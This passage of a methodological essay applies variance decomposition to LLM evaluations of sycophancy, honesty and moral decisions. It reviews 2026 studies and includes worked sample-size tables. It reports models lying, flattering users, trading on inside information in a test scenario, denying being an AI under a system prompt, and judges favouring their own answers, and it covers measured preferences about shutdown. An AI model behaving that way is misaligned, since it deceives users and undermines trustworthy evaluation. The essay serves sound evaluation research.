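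A single lie in an honesty test is also weak evidence that a model would lie again. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), resampling or paraphrasing flipped deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. The paper also identified the scenarios in which each model became more honest when it reasoned before answering. The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.17 (the scenarios on both lists divided by those on either), which the paper attributes to peculiarities of each model. That would be an interaction between model and scenario, but the overlap would also be 0.17 if reasoning made each model more honest in a random 29% of scenarios.

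### Moral decisions under paraphrase

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitored a chemical plant and had to decide whether to stop a leak without the required approval. In the second, it decided whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could tell a bank customer about data policies or just send a link. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes. Every model answered each combination 100 times, so models and prompts were fully crossed. The researchers didn't need a judge because each decision was a software command that the model either issued or didn't.

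Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. With 100 answers per cell, resampling alone would make the largest of a model's 15 spreads across paraphrases (three scenarios at five levels of stakes) about 20 points, but it was at least 46 in all nine models. These are each model's largest spreads, so the typical effect of a paraphrase was smaller. The spreads also combine the main effect of paraphrases, which would move all models in the same direction, with the interaction between model and paraphrase.

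In the audit of political questionnaires, wording accounted for about 1% of the variance. Libert and colleagues rewrote whole scenarios instead of one line, which probably explains much of the difference. A questionnaire score also pools dozens of answers, so reactions to wording partly cancel out, whereas each rate here concerns a single decision.

Libert and colleagues then scored each model in each scenario from 0 to 1. To score well, a model has to decide the same way across paraphrases, shift its choices in one direction as the stakes rise, avoid choosing an option about half the time, and choose the option that everyone involved prefers, if there is one. The table shows four of the nine models.

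| | Chemical leak | Bank customer | Elderly customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

A model's standing in one scenario did not predict its standing in another. Across the nine models, the published scores correlate at −0.58 between the leak and the bank, 0.38 between the leak and the elderly customer, and −0.34 between the bank and the elderly customer. In a two-way analysis of the 27 scores, the estimated variance for the main effect of models is negative, so it counts as zero. Scenarios and the interaction each account for about half of the variance. Each score is based on 3,500 answers, so sampling error explains little of the interaction. But with only nine models and three scenarios, the data don't rule out a moderate main effect of models.

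The scores also measure only how consistently a model decides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told the bank customer about the policies, and Kimi K2.6 withheld this information 85 to 90% of the time, yet both scored about 0.8. The results therefore don't show whether, for example, a model that tends to be open in one situation also tends to be open in others.

Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot currently apply in a meaningful way to agents built on language models. The effects of paraphrasing are a good reason to distrust a test with only one wording of each scenario. But their conclusion seems too strong, because some models behaved consistently in some jobs. Sensitivity to circumstances can also be desirable, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending an upgrade 96% of the time to 2% as the price rose.

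### Rates near 0 or 1

A model that always or never does something looks perfectly stable. In an additional test, Libert and colleagues reworded a published scenario that tempts a model to trade on inside information. Llama 3.3 did so in 0% to 89% of trials, depending on the wording, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never did in 27,000 trials. These three models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognize this well-known scenario. The test can't distinguish these explanations or rank the three models.

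Rates near 0 or 1 also distort the variance components. The usual remedy is a logistic analysis, which replaces a rate *p* with its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In this invented example, an emotional framing raises every model's log-odds of flattering the user by 1.

| | Neutral | Emotional | Change in rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 1 |
| Model B | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 1 |
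| Model C | 5% | 13% | 8 points | 1 |

An ordinary analysis of the rates would find an interaction, because model A seems far more sensitive than model B, but a logistic analysis would find none. Both scales are valid, since a user may care about the extra flattering answers while a researcher wants to know whether the models react differently. Ceilings also affect Huang and colleagues' sensitivity score. A model that is sycophantic in 95% of its answers can't score above 0.10, so a ceiling effect may partly explain the stable affirmation they found on requests for advice.

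In *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit to being an AI. Their logistic analysis is probably the closest any honesty test has come to the full decomposition. They collected questions from about 750 people and put the direct ones, such as "Are you a bot?", to 17 text models and 6 speech models in roles such as customer service agent or AI companion. The text models' rates of admitting it ranged from 8% to 92%.

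The question's phrasing accounted for 26% of the variance in text and 37% in speech, and the model accounted for 18% and 10%. These are shares of variance in log-odds, so they aren't comparable with the shares from ordinary analyses. A logistic analysis also fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.3, instead of estimating it from the data. Researchers can choose whether to count this residual in the total, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which calculates shares in the same way, treats it as optional. Leaving it out of the text analysis would raise the model's share from 18% to about 27% and the phrasing's share from 26% to about 39%.

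The analysis has no term for the interaction between model and question. In an ordinary analysis, the variance from a missing interaction goes into the residual. Here the residual is fixed, so the other components shrink instead. The 18% and 26% may therefore both differ from what a full analysis would give, although their ratio is probably about right.

Gausen and colleagues write that "How you ask matters more than which model you ask". This is true of a single answer, but an average over hundreds of questions can still rank the models reliably. The four models tested in both text and speech ranked in the same order in both, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This order holds for ordinary roles, but when the system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 never to say it was an AI, its disclosure rate fell to below 5%, from almost 90% without a role.

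### A consistent order of developers

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) provides the best evidence for stable differences in sycophancy. Bosnjakovic tested 18 models from six developers on 14 scales of deficiencies, including several kinds of sycophancy, overconfidence and false balance (presenting two sides as equal when the evidence favors one). A typical scale has about 170 short passages, each with a blank that the model fills with one of five options, scored from 1 to 5.

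Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers that had models tested on every scale. Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest deficiency on 13 of the 14 scales, and Meta had the highest on 10. Kendall's W was 0.527, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.49 between pairs of scales. Some scales overlap (five concern sycophancy or deference, and false balance appears twice), but merging the five and counting false balance once still gives a W of 0.50.

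Consistent differences between models would tend to keep developers in the same order from scale to scale even if developers made no difference, just as they would for models grouped alphabetically. The amount of variation between developers' averages is better evidence of a developer effect. If developers made no difference, averages of three models would vary about 0.58 times as much as single models from one developer. On most scales the ratio was higher, from 0.84 for false balance to 2.09 for moral sycophancy.

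A developer's rank can still be a poor guide to a particular model. On false balance, where lower scores are better, Anthropic's three models scored between 1.40 and 1.45, while Meta's ranged from 1.34 to 2.23. Meta had the worst average because of one small model, but its Llama 3.3 70B did better than all three Anthropic models.

The differences are also small for single answers. On deference to authority, Mistral averaged 1.94 and Anthropic 1.59. If we pick one answer from each at random and count ties as half, Mistral's is more deferential 62% of the time. Bosnjakovic acknowledges that the tests for such pairs overstate significance, because each developer's hundreds of answers come from only three or four models. Each model answered each passage only once, at temperature zero, so we can't separate the interaction between model and passage from resampling variance.

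On scales without a right answer, such as attitudes to economic inequality, the developers did not rank in a consistent order (W = 0.289). Bosnjakovic infers that developers differ reliably in resisting deficiencies but not in ideological lean. But only three of these scales covered all five developers. Even if the three scales had agreed as well as the deficiency scales did, W would have been about 0.66, which is not significant with three scales.

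The consistent order of developers is compatible with Libert and colleagues' finding that standing did not carry over between scenarios, even apart from the difference in the behaviors measured. A long scale can clearly show a weak tendency that three scenarios would miss. Suppose differences between models have a variance of 5, and a model's reactions to single items, including noise, have a variance of 45. Scores on two single items would then correlate at 0.10, while averages over two sets of 170 items would correlate at 0.95.

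### What Google's study means by a disposition

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, define dispositions as "the underlying tendencies that shape people's responses in social contexts". The Google-led team turned statements from psychological questionnaires into about 2,500 situational judgment tests and kept 2,357 after human checks. In each test, a user asks for advice on choosing between two actions, such as booking a trip before a sale ends or checking their savings first. One action expresses a trait (here impulsiveness) and the other opposes it. The remaining traits were empathy, assertiveness and emotion regulation.

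The researchers measured a model's disposition as the percentage of its answers that recommend the action expressing the trait. This percentage is an average over situations, so differences between models are a main effect. All 25 models answered every test 20 times, giving about 1.2 million answers. These data would allow the full decomposition for advice about emotions and conflicts, but the researchers used them to compare the models with people.

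When asked repeatedly, the models mostly gave the same advice more than 90% of the time, even on tests that divided people. Suppose a model recommends the impulsive action in 60% of all its answers, but gives its preferred advice 90% of the time on each test. Differences between repeated answers to the same test then account for 0.09 / 0.24, or 38%, of the variance in its answers, and differences between tests account for the other 62%. Such a model firmly recommends the impulsive action on some tests and firmly advises against it on others, so a different selection of tests could change its average considerably.

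Taubenfeld and colleagues call the models overconfident because people disagreed much more on the same tests. But this compares two different components of variance. Each person answered a test once, so the disagreement among people is variance between persons, while a model's 20 answers vary only through resampling. One person who answered the same question 20 times might be as consistent as a model. The prompt also encouraged models to commit to one action. The charge of overconfidence is fair if a model is supposed to represent the range of opinion in a population, as in a simulated survey.

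The study also shows why a model's average behavior across situations is preferable to its description of itself. All 25 models rated themselves below the middle of the scale for impulsiveness, but on the tests where people were divided, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

### The judge as a facet

Many of these tests use a language model to grade the answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues used one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and found no errors in a random sample of 100 of its decisions. That is reassuring for a choice between two actions, but judges agree less about quality or tone. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 80 general questions and grade one another's answers from 1 to 10.

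| Answers by | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

If we treat models and judges as random, the models that wrote the answers account for roughly 40% of the variance in these averages, the judges for 30%, and the interaction for 30%. As with prompts, the judges' main effect matters only for claims about absolute scores, while the interaction changes the models' ranking. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. The generalizability coefficient is about 0.57 for one judge and 0.87 for an average over five.

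Each judge also scored its own answers higher than the main effects predict, by 0.27 to 1.15 points. Part of this comes from how judges use the scale. Qwen gave all five models nearly the same score, which puts the weaker ones, including itself, above the prediction. But GPT scored its own answers 0.61 points above the prediction, compared with 0.11 for Gemini's and −0.04 for Claude's, which looks more like favoritism.

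Adding questions does not reduce a judge's bias. With one judge and 80 questions, noise and differences between questions contribute about 0.04 to the variance of Qwen's average score, and the choice of judge contributes 0.95. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* makes the same point about scoring methods in general, whose effects shrink only when researchers average over several methods.

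Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the answers, which requires no more gradings than using one judge. With five gradings per question, rotation picked a different top model from the full panel 20% of the time, compared with 51% for a single judge. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share. For example, if every judge misclassifies agreement as kindness, the panel will underestimate sycophancy in all the models.

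Ratings can depend more on the judge than on what is being rated. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the model doing the rating accounted for 30% of the variance and the person it rated for only 10.5%. In the five-day project, GPT-4o judged honesty and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged sycophancy. Some models looked much worse on one test than on the other, but some of that difference could come from the judges, because neither judge scored both tests.

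## What evidence each kind of disposition claim needs

A tester who calls a language model sycophantic could be making any of four claims. Good evidence for one can be useless for another. For example, a model may flatter its users constantly but no more than other models do.

| Claim | Example | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Model A flatters the user in 30% of its answers to these prompts | Many answers from model A, and a random sample of prompts if the claim extends beyond the ones tested |
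| Comparison | Model A flatters users more than model B does | Both models on the same prompts, and enough prompts to average out the models' particular reactions |
| Conditional pattern | Model A flatters users who are upset | Several prompts from upset users, and similar prompts from calm ones |
| Shared tendency | Chatbots flatter their users | The average level of several unrelated models, and a standard to compare it with |

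The amount of data each claim needs depends on the variance components. The calculations in this section use the components from the worked example at the start (0.5 for models, 2.0 for prompts, 1.5 for the interaction and 1.0 for the residual) and assume they describe flattery scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

### How much one model flatters

A claim about model A's level can be tested on model A alone. If the claim covers only the prompts tested, the only error comes from resampling. If it also covers similar prompts, the average also depends on which prompts the tester picked, so the main effect of prompts and the interaction both count as error. The table shows 95% margins of error for model A's average score.

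| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Margin for these prompts only | Margin for prompts like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±0.2 | ±3.7 |
| 10 | 4 | ±0.3 | ±1.2 |
| 50 | 1 | ±0.3 | ±0.6 |

A tester who sends one prompt 100 times might report a flattery score of 5.0 ± 0.2. This is correct for that prompt, but the margin for flattery in general is more than a third of the scale in each direction. The tester can't calculate the wider margin from these 100 answers, because one prompt gives no information about how much scores vary between prompts.

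Repeated answers must also be newly generated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language models graded the same answers three times. At first, the service handling the requests returned a stored copy of an earlier grade in 99.8% of cases, which made the resampling variance look like zero.

aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, the guide to a software package for evaluating AI systems, recommends the dependability coefficient for deciding whether a score is above a fixed bar. But that coefficient compares the error with the variance between models. It would rise if the tester added an extremely flattering model to the study, although model A's own score would be no more certain than before. For a single model, a margin of error in points is more useful. If the bar is 5, a model that averages 2.0 with a margin of 1.2 is clearly below it, and a model that averages 4.5 with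 the same margin may not be.

### Whether one model flatters more than another

When both models answer the same prompts, the main effect of prompts cancels out, but the interaction between model and prompt remains and determines how large the study has to be.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Answers per model | Generalizability | Dependability | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
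| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 1.2 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.6 points |

The design with one prompt needs the most answers and is by far the least reliable. Suppose the prompt asks for an opinion on a poem, and model A scores 1.5 points higher on it than the main effects predict. Each of the 100 answers includes the same 1.5 points, so their average does too. Averaging cancels out only the random variation between answers. On a prompt about a business plan, model A would have a different interaction effect, possibly a negative one, so averaging over both prompts would reduce the error. With one prompt, the interaction contributes 1.5 to the error variance however often the tester repeats the prompt, and the generalizability coefficient can't exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25.

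For a coefficient of 0.80, the tester needs 20 prompts with one answer each, or 14 prompts with four answers each. With 11 prompts, no number of repeats would be enough. For a fixed number of answers, new prompts are therefore better than repeats, unless good prompts are hard to write. A tester who plans to use one answer per prompt doesn't need to know how the error divides between interaction and resampling, because only their sum (2.5 here) affects the result.

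The last column of the table gives the smallest observed difference between two models that would be statistically significant, using a formula that Anand uses, 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). Two models picked at random would differ by about 0.8 points on average, so the study with ten prompts would miss many ordinary differences despite its respectable coefficient of 0.74. Even a true difference of 1.2 points would reach significance only about half the time.

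Some published leaderboards leave out this kind of error. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks, and its intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reanalyzed the results and found that these intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When the intervals also include variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that lets a model work on the tasks), they overlap in all 16 pairs. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, but a reader can't safely conclude from the leaderboard which is better.

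Relying on a single judge limits a comparison's reliability, as relying on a single prompt does. On questions from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, Anand estimated that the generalizability coefficient for one current judge would stay just below 0.80 however many questions the tester added. On three other sets of questions, the limit was between 0.83 and 0.93. Asking the judge which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit to 0.99. But a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the tester has to present each pair in both orders.

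Anand also collected 60 improvements that papers had reported in scores given by language-model judges. Converted to a scale from 0 to 5, the median improvement was 0.28 points, while the smallest significant differences in Anand's own data ranged from 0.41 to 1.24. Many of these improvements may be noise, but the comparison probably exaggerates the problem, partly because Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge. Also, if a paper compares a model with a modified version of itself, the two versions' scores probably vary in similar ways across questions and judges, so smaller differences can be real.

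### Whether a model flatters upset users

The claim that model A flatters upset users could be only about how much it flatters them, but it usually also implies that it flatters them more than it flatters calm users. In this invented example, the tester wrote a calm and an upset version of each request, and averaged so many answers that random variation between answers no longer matters.

| Request | Calm user | Upset user | Difference |
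|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a poem | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Review a business plan | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Check an essay | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Settle an argument with a friend | 6 | 5 | −1 |

A tester who used only the poem would report a strong reaction to upset users. The 4-point difference is real, but it comes from the combination of an upset user and a poem. Over all four requests, the average difference is 1 point, with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 4.4, so model A may not react to upset users in general. To reduce the margin of error to 1 point, the tester would need about 20 pairs of prompts.

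A claim that model A reacts to upset users more than other models do requires the other models to answer the same prompts. Suppose 0.5 of the interaction variance of 1.5 comes from how models react to types of user, and 1.0 from how they react to particular prompts. If the main effects are known, one prompt from an upset user measures the models' reactions to that type of user with a reliability of at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.0) = 0.33. Ten such prompts with four answers each raise the reliability to 0.80.

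The tester should also choose the type of user in advance. With 10 models and 20 types of user, there are 200 conditional claims to test, and about 10 would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. A claim found by such a search needs to be tested on new prompts of the same type, as in the recurrence test for people.

A conditional pattern can also depend on how the tester measures it. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes relevant to AI welfare, such as shutdown or losing memories between conversations. Each model answered questions about every outcome five times in each of five question formats, such as choosing between two outcomes or predicting a choice it was about to make. The main analysis covers five models because the other three gave too few usable answers.

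Hung asked whether each model had its own profile of preferences, such as being unusually averse to shutdown. Of the variance that distinguished one model's profile from another's, 12.4% was common to the five formats and the rest was specific to particular formats. Averaged over the five formats, the profiles had a generalizability coefficient of 0.35, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

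These results are a good reason to doubt a profile based on one format. They are weaker evidence that the models have no stable preferences, because the formats may not all measure the same thing. For example, a model can mispredict its own choice even if the choice is stable. Tests of sycophancy have a similar problem, since praising a bad poem and giving up a correct answer under pressure are different behaviors. A tester has to decide whether "flatters upset users" is meant to cover both.

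### Tendencies that all models share

Suppose that five models all average 8 for flattery on every prompt, with some variation when the same prompt is resampled. The variance component for models is zero, and so is their share of the total variance. Both would also be zero if all five averaged 1. A variance share measures differences, so a tendency that every model has to the same degree doesn't affect it, however strong the tendency is. The tendency appears only in the grand mean, which isn't part of any variance component.

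A between-model variance component of zero is not evidence that models lack a disposition. In Hung's study, this component was zero for 4 of the 15 outcomes. The models may have shared the same attitude toward those outcomes, or their results may have varied so much across formats that no differences between models were visible.

Evidence for a shared tendency has to come from the average level, and the error in that average depends on the number of models as well as the number of prompts:

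> error variance = V(models)/*m* + V(prompts)/*p* + V(interaction)/(*m* × *p*) + V(residual)/(*m* × *p* × *s*)

Here *m* is the number of models, *p* the number of prompts and *s* the number of samples per prompt. With 5 models, 10 prompts and 4 samples per prompt, the average flattery score has a margin of error of about ±1.1. Adding prompts can't reduce the margin below ±0.6 with only 5 models. With 20 models and 50 prompts, one sample per prompt gives a margin of ±0.5.

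An average of 8 also needs a standard of comparison. If people who answered the same prompts also averaged 8, the models would be no more flattering than people. To show that chatbots flatter because of how companies train them, the tester needs to compare them with models that lack that training.

### Which models are in the comparison

The models' share of the variance depends on which models are included, just as it depends on the range of prompts. Anand had judges compare the answers of 11 systems with those of a fixed baseline. Leaving out the two systems from 2023 halved the variance component for systems and cut its share of the total from 34% to 20%. Similarly, a sycophancy study that includes one old, extremely flattering model could report a large model component and a high generalizability coefficient, yet be unable to rank the models that people actually use. Stanford AIMS Lab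 also warns that a benchmark can be reliable overall but unreliable for the best models if every item is easy for them.

Related models also provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Suppose the model variance of 0.5 consists of 0.4 between developers and 0.1 between models from the same developer. The average of six models from two developers is then only as precise as an average of 2.3 unrelated models. Two of the eight models in Hung's study, Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3, share the same base weights and differ only in later training. They are useful for studying the effects of later training, but they don't count as two independent examples of language models. The 42 systems in the main part of Anand's study were 14 models with three prompt configurations each, so they probably provide less information about how models vary than 42 unrelated models would.

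Even with unrelated models, an estimate from five of them is very imprecise, as the worked example showed. The table shows how the 95% interval for that estimate of 0.5 changes with more models, under the same assumptions. It also gives the corresponding intervals for the models' share of total variance (10%) and for the generalizability coefficient with ten prompts and four samples (0.74).

| Models | Component | Share of total variance | Generalizability coefficient |
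|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 to 5.4 | 1% to 55% | 0.28 to 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.09 to 3.9 | 2% to 46% | 0.33 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.22 to 1.3 | 5% to 22% | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.35 to 0.74 | 7% to 14% | 0.66 to 0.81 |

A study of five or six models can't show whether models account for almost none of the variance or about half of it. Even if the true component is 0.5, about one in ten studies with five models would estimate it as zero or less. More prompts or samples would not solve this, because the error comes mainly from which five models are in the study.

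The smallest significant difference can be estimated much more precisely, because its formula doesn't include the variance between models. In Anand's data, its interval was about ±7%, while the interval for the variance between models was wider than the estimate itself. A tester with only five models can therefore make well-supported claims about pairs of them, given enough prompts, but they still wouldn't know how much language models in general differ in sycophancy.

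### Two studies that planned from components

Some recent work uses variance components in this way to decide how to spend a budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, first dated April 2026, applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges each classified 141 items as safe or unsafe, eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 judgments cost about $12. The study aimed to estimate the rate of safe answers, which is a claim about level, so its analysis has no component for differences between tested models.

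In the April version, the interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges disagreed about only a few borderline items. The paper recommends using all 141 items with three wordings, three judges and no repeats. This design costs nine times as much as using one wording and one judge, and cuts the standard error by 49%. Five wordings and eight repeats would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the error by only another 3%.

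For MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the paper recommends adding questions first, because questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance and wording for 0.5%. Once the tester has used all the available questions, the rest of the budget should go to new wordings, not repeats. This halved the error compared with the usual single-wording test on the same budget. The gain came at larger budgets, because a tester who still has unused questions can add those instead.

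*Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, July 2026) was designed to compare brands rather than models. Three language models answered questions about 20 Central and Eastern European brands in eight languages, and a classifier scored how positive each of the 12,933 answers was. Brands take the place that models had in the earlier calculations, and the language model is one of the conditions, along with language and wording.

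Among prompts with repeated answers, the main effect of language accounted for 31.6% of the variance, resampling for 34.8% and brand for only 0.7%. The interaction between brand and language accounted for 8.6%, and the interactions of brand with model and with wording were estimated at zero. More complicated interactions accounted for another 22.3%.

Żatuchin starts from a common design with 25 answers per brand: one language, one model, five paraphrases and five repeats. He recommends adding languages first, then models, then paraphrases, and repeats last. The study compares additions that require different numbers of answers, so the table uses the published variance components to compare them all at 100 answers per brand.

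| What the tester increases | Reduction in error variance for comparing brands |
|---|---|
| Repeats, from 5 to 20 | 7% |
| Paraphrases, from 5 to 20 | 30% |
| Models, from 1 to 4 | 30% |
| Languages, from 1 to 4 | 75% |

Adding languages still clearly reduces the error variance most, and adding repeats reduces it least. Adding models and adding paraphrases help equally, so the recommendation to add models before paraphrases has little support. The tester could also reduce the error variance by 25% with the same number of runs by using 25 paraphrases once each instead of five paraphrases five times each.

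However, the brands remain hard to rank. The generalizability coefficient is only 0.36 with all eight languages, all three models, 15 paraphrases and five repeats. If a company cares only about these eight languages, language becomes a fixed facet, and the same variance components give a coefficient of about 0.96.

All of these figures are rough. The classifier scored 91.9% of the answers as exactly neutral, so the differences between brands come from the other 8.1%. Żatuchin also tested only three models, only one of which could search for information, and had not yet calculated confidence intervals for the components. The estimate of zero for the interaction between brand and model is therefore weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter. Żatuchin declares a commercial interest because the company behind the study sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.
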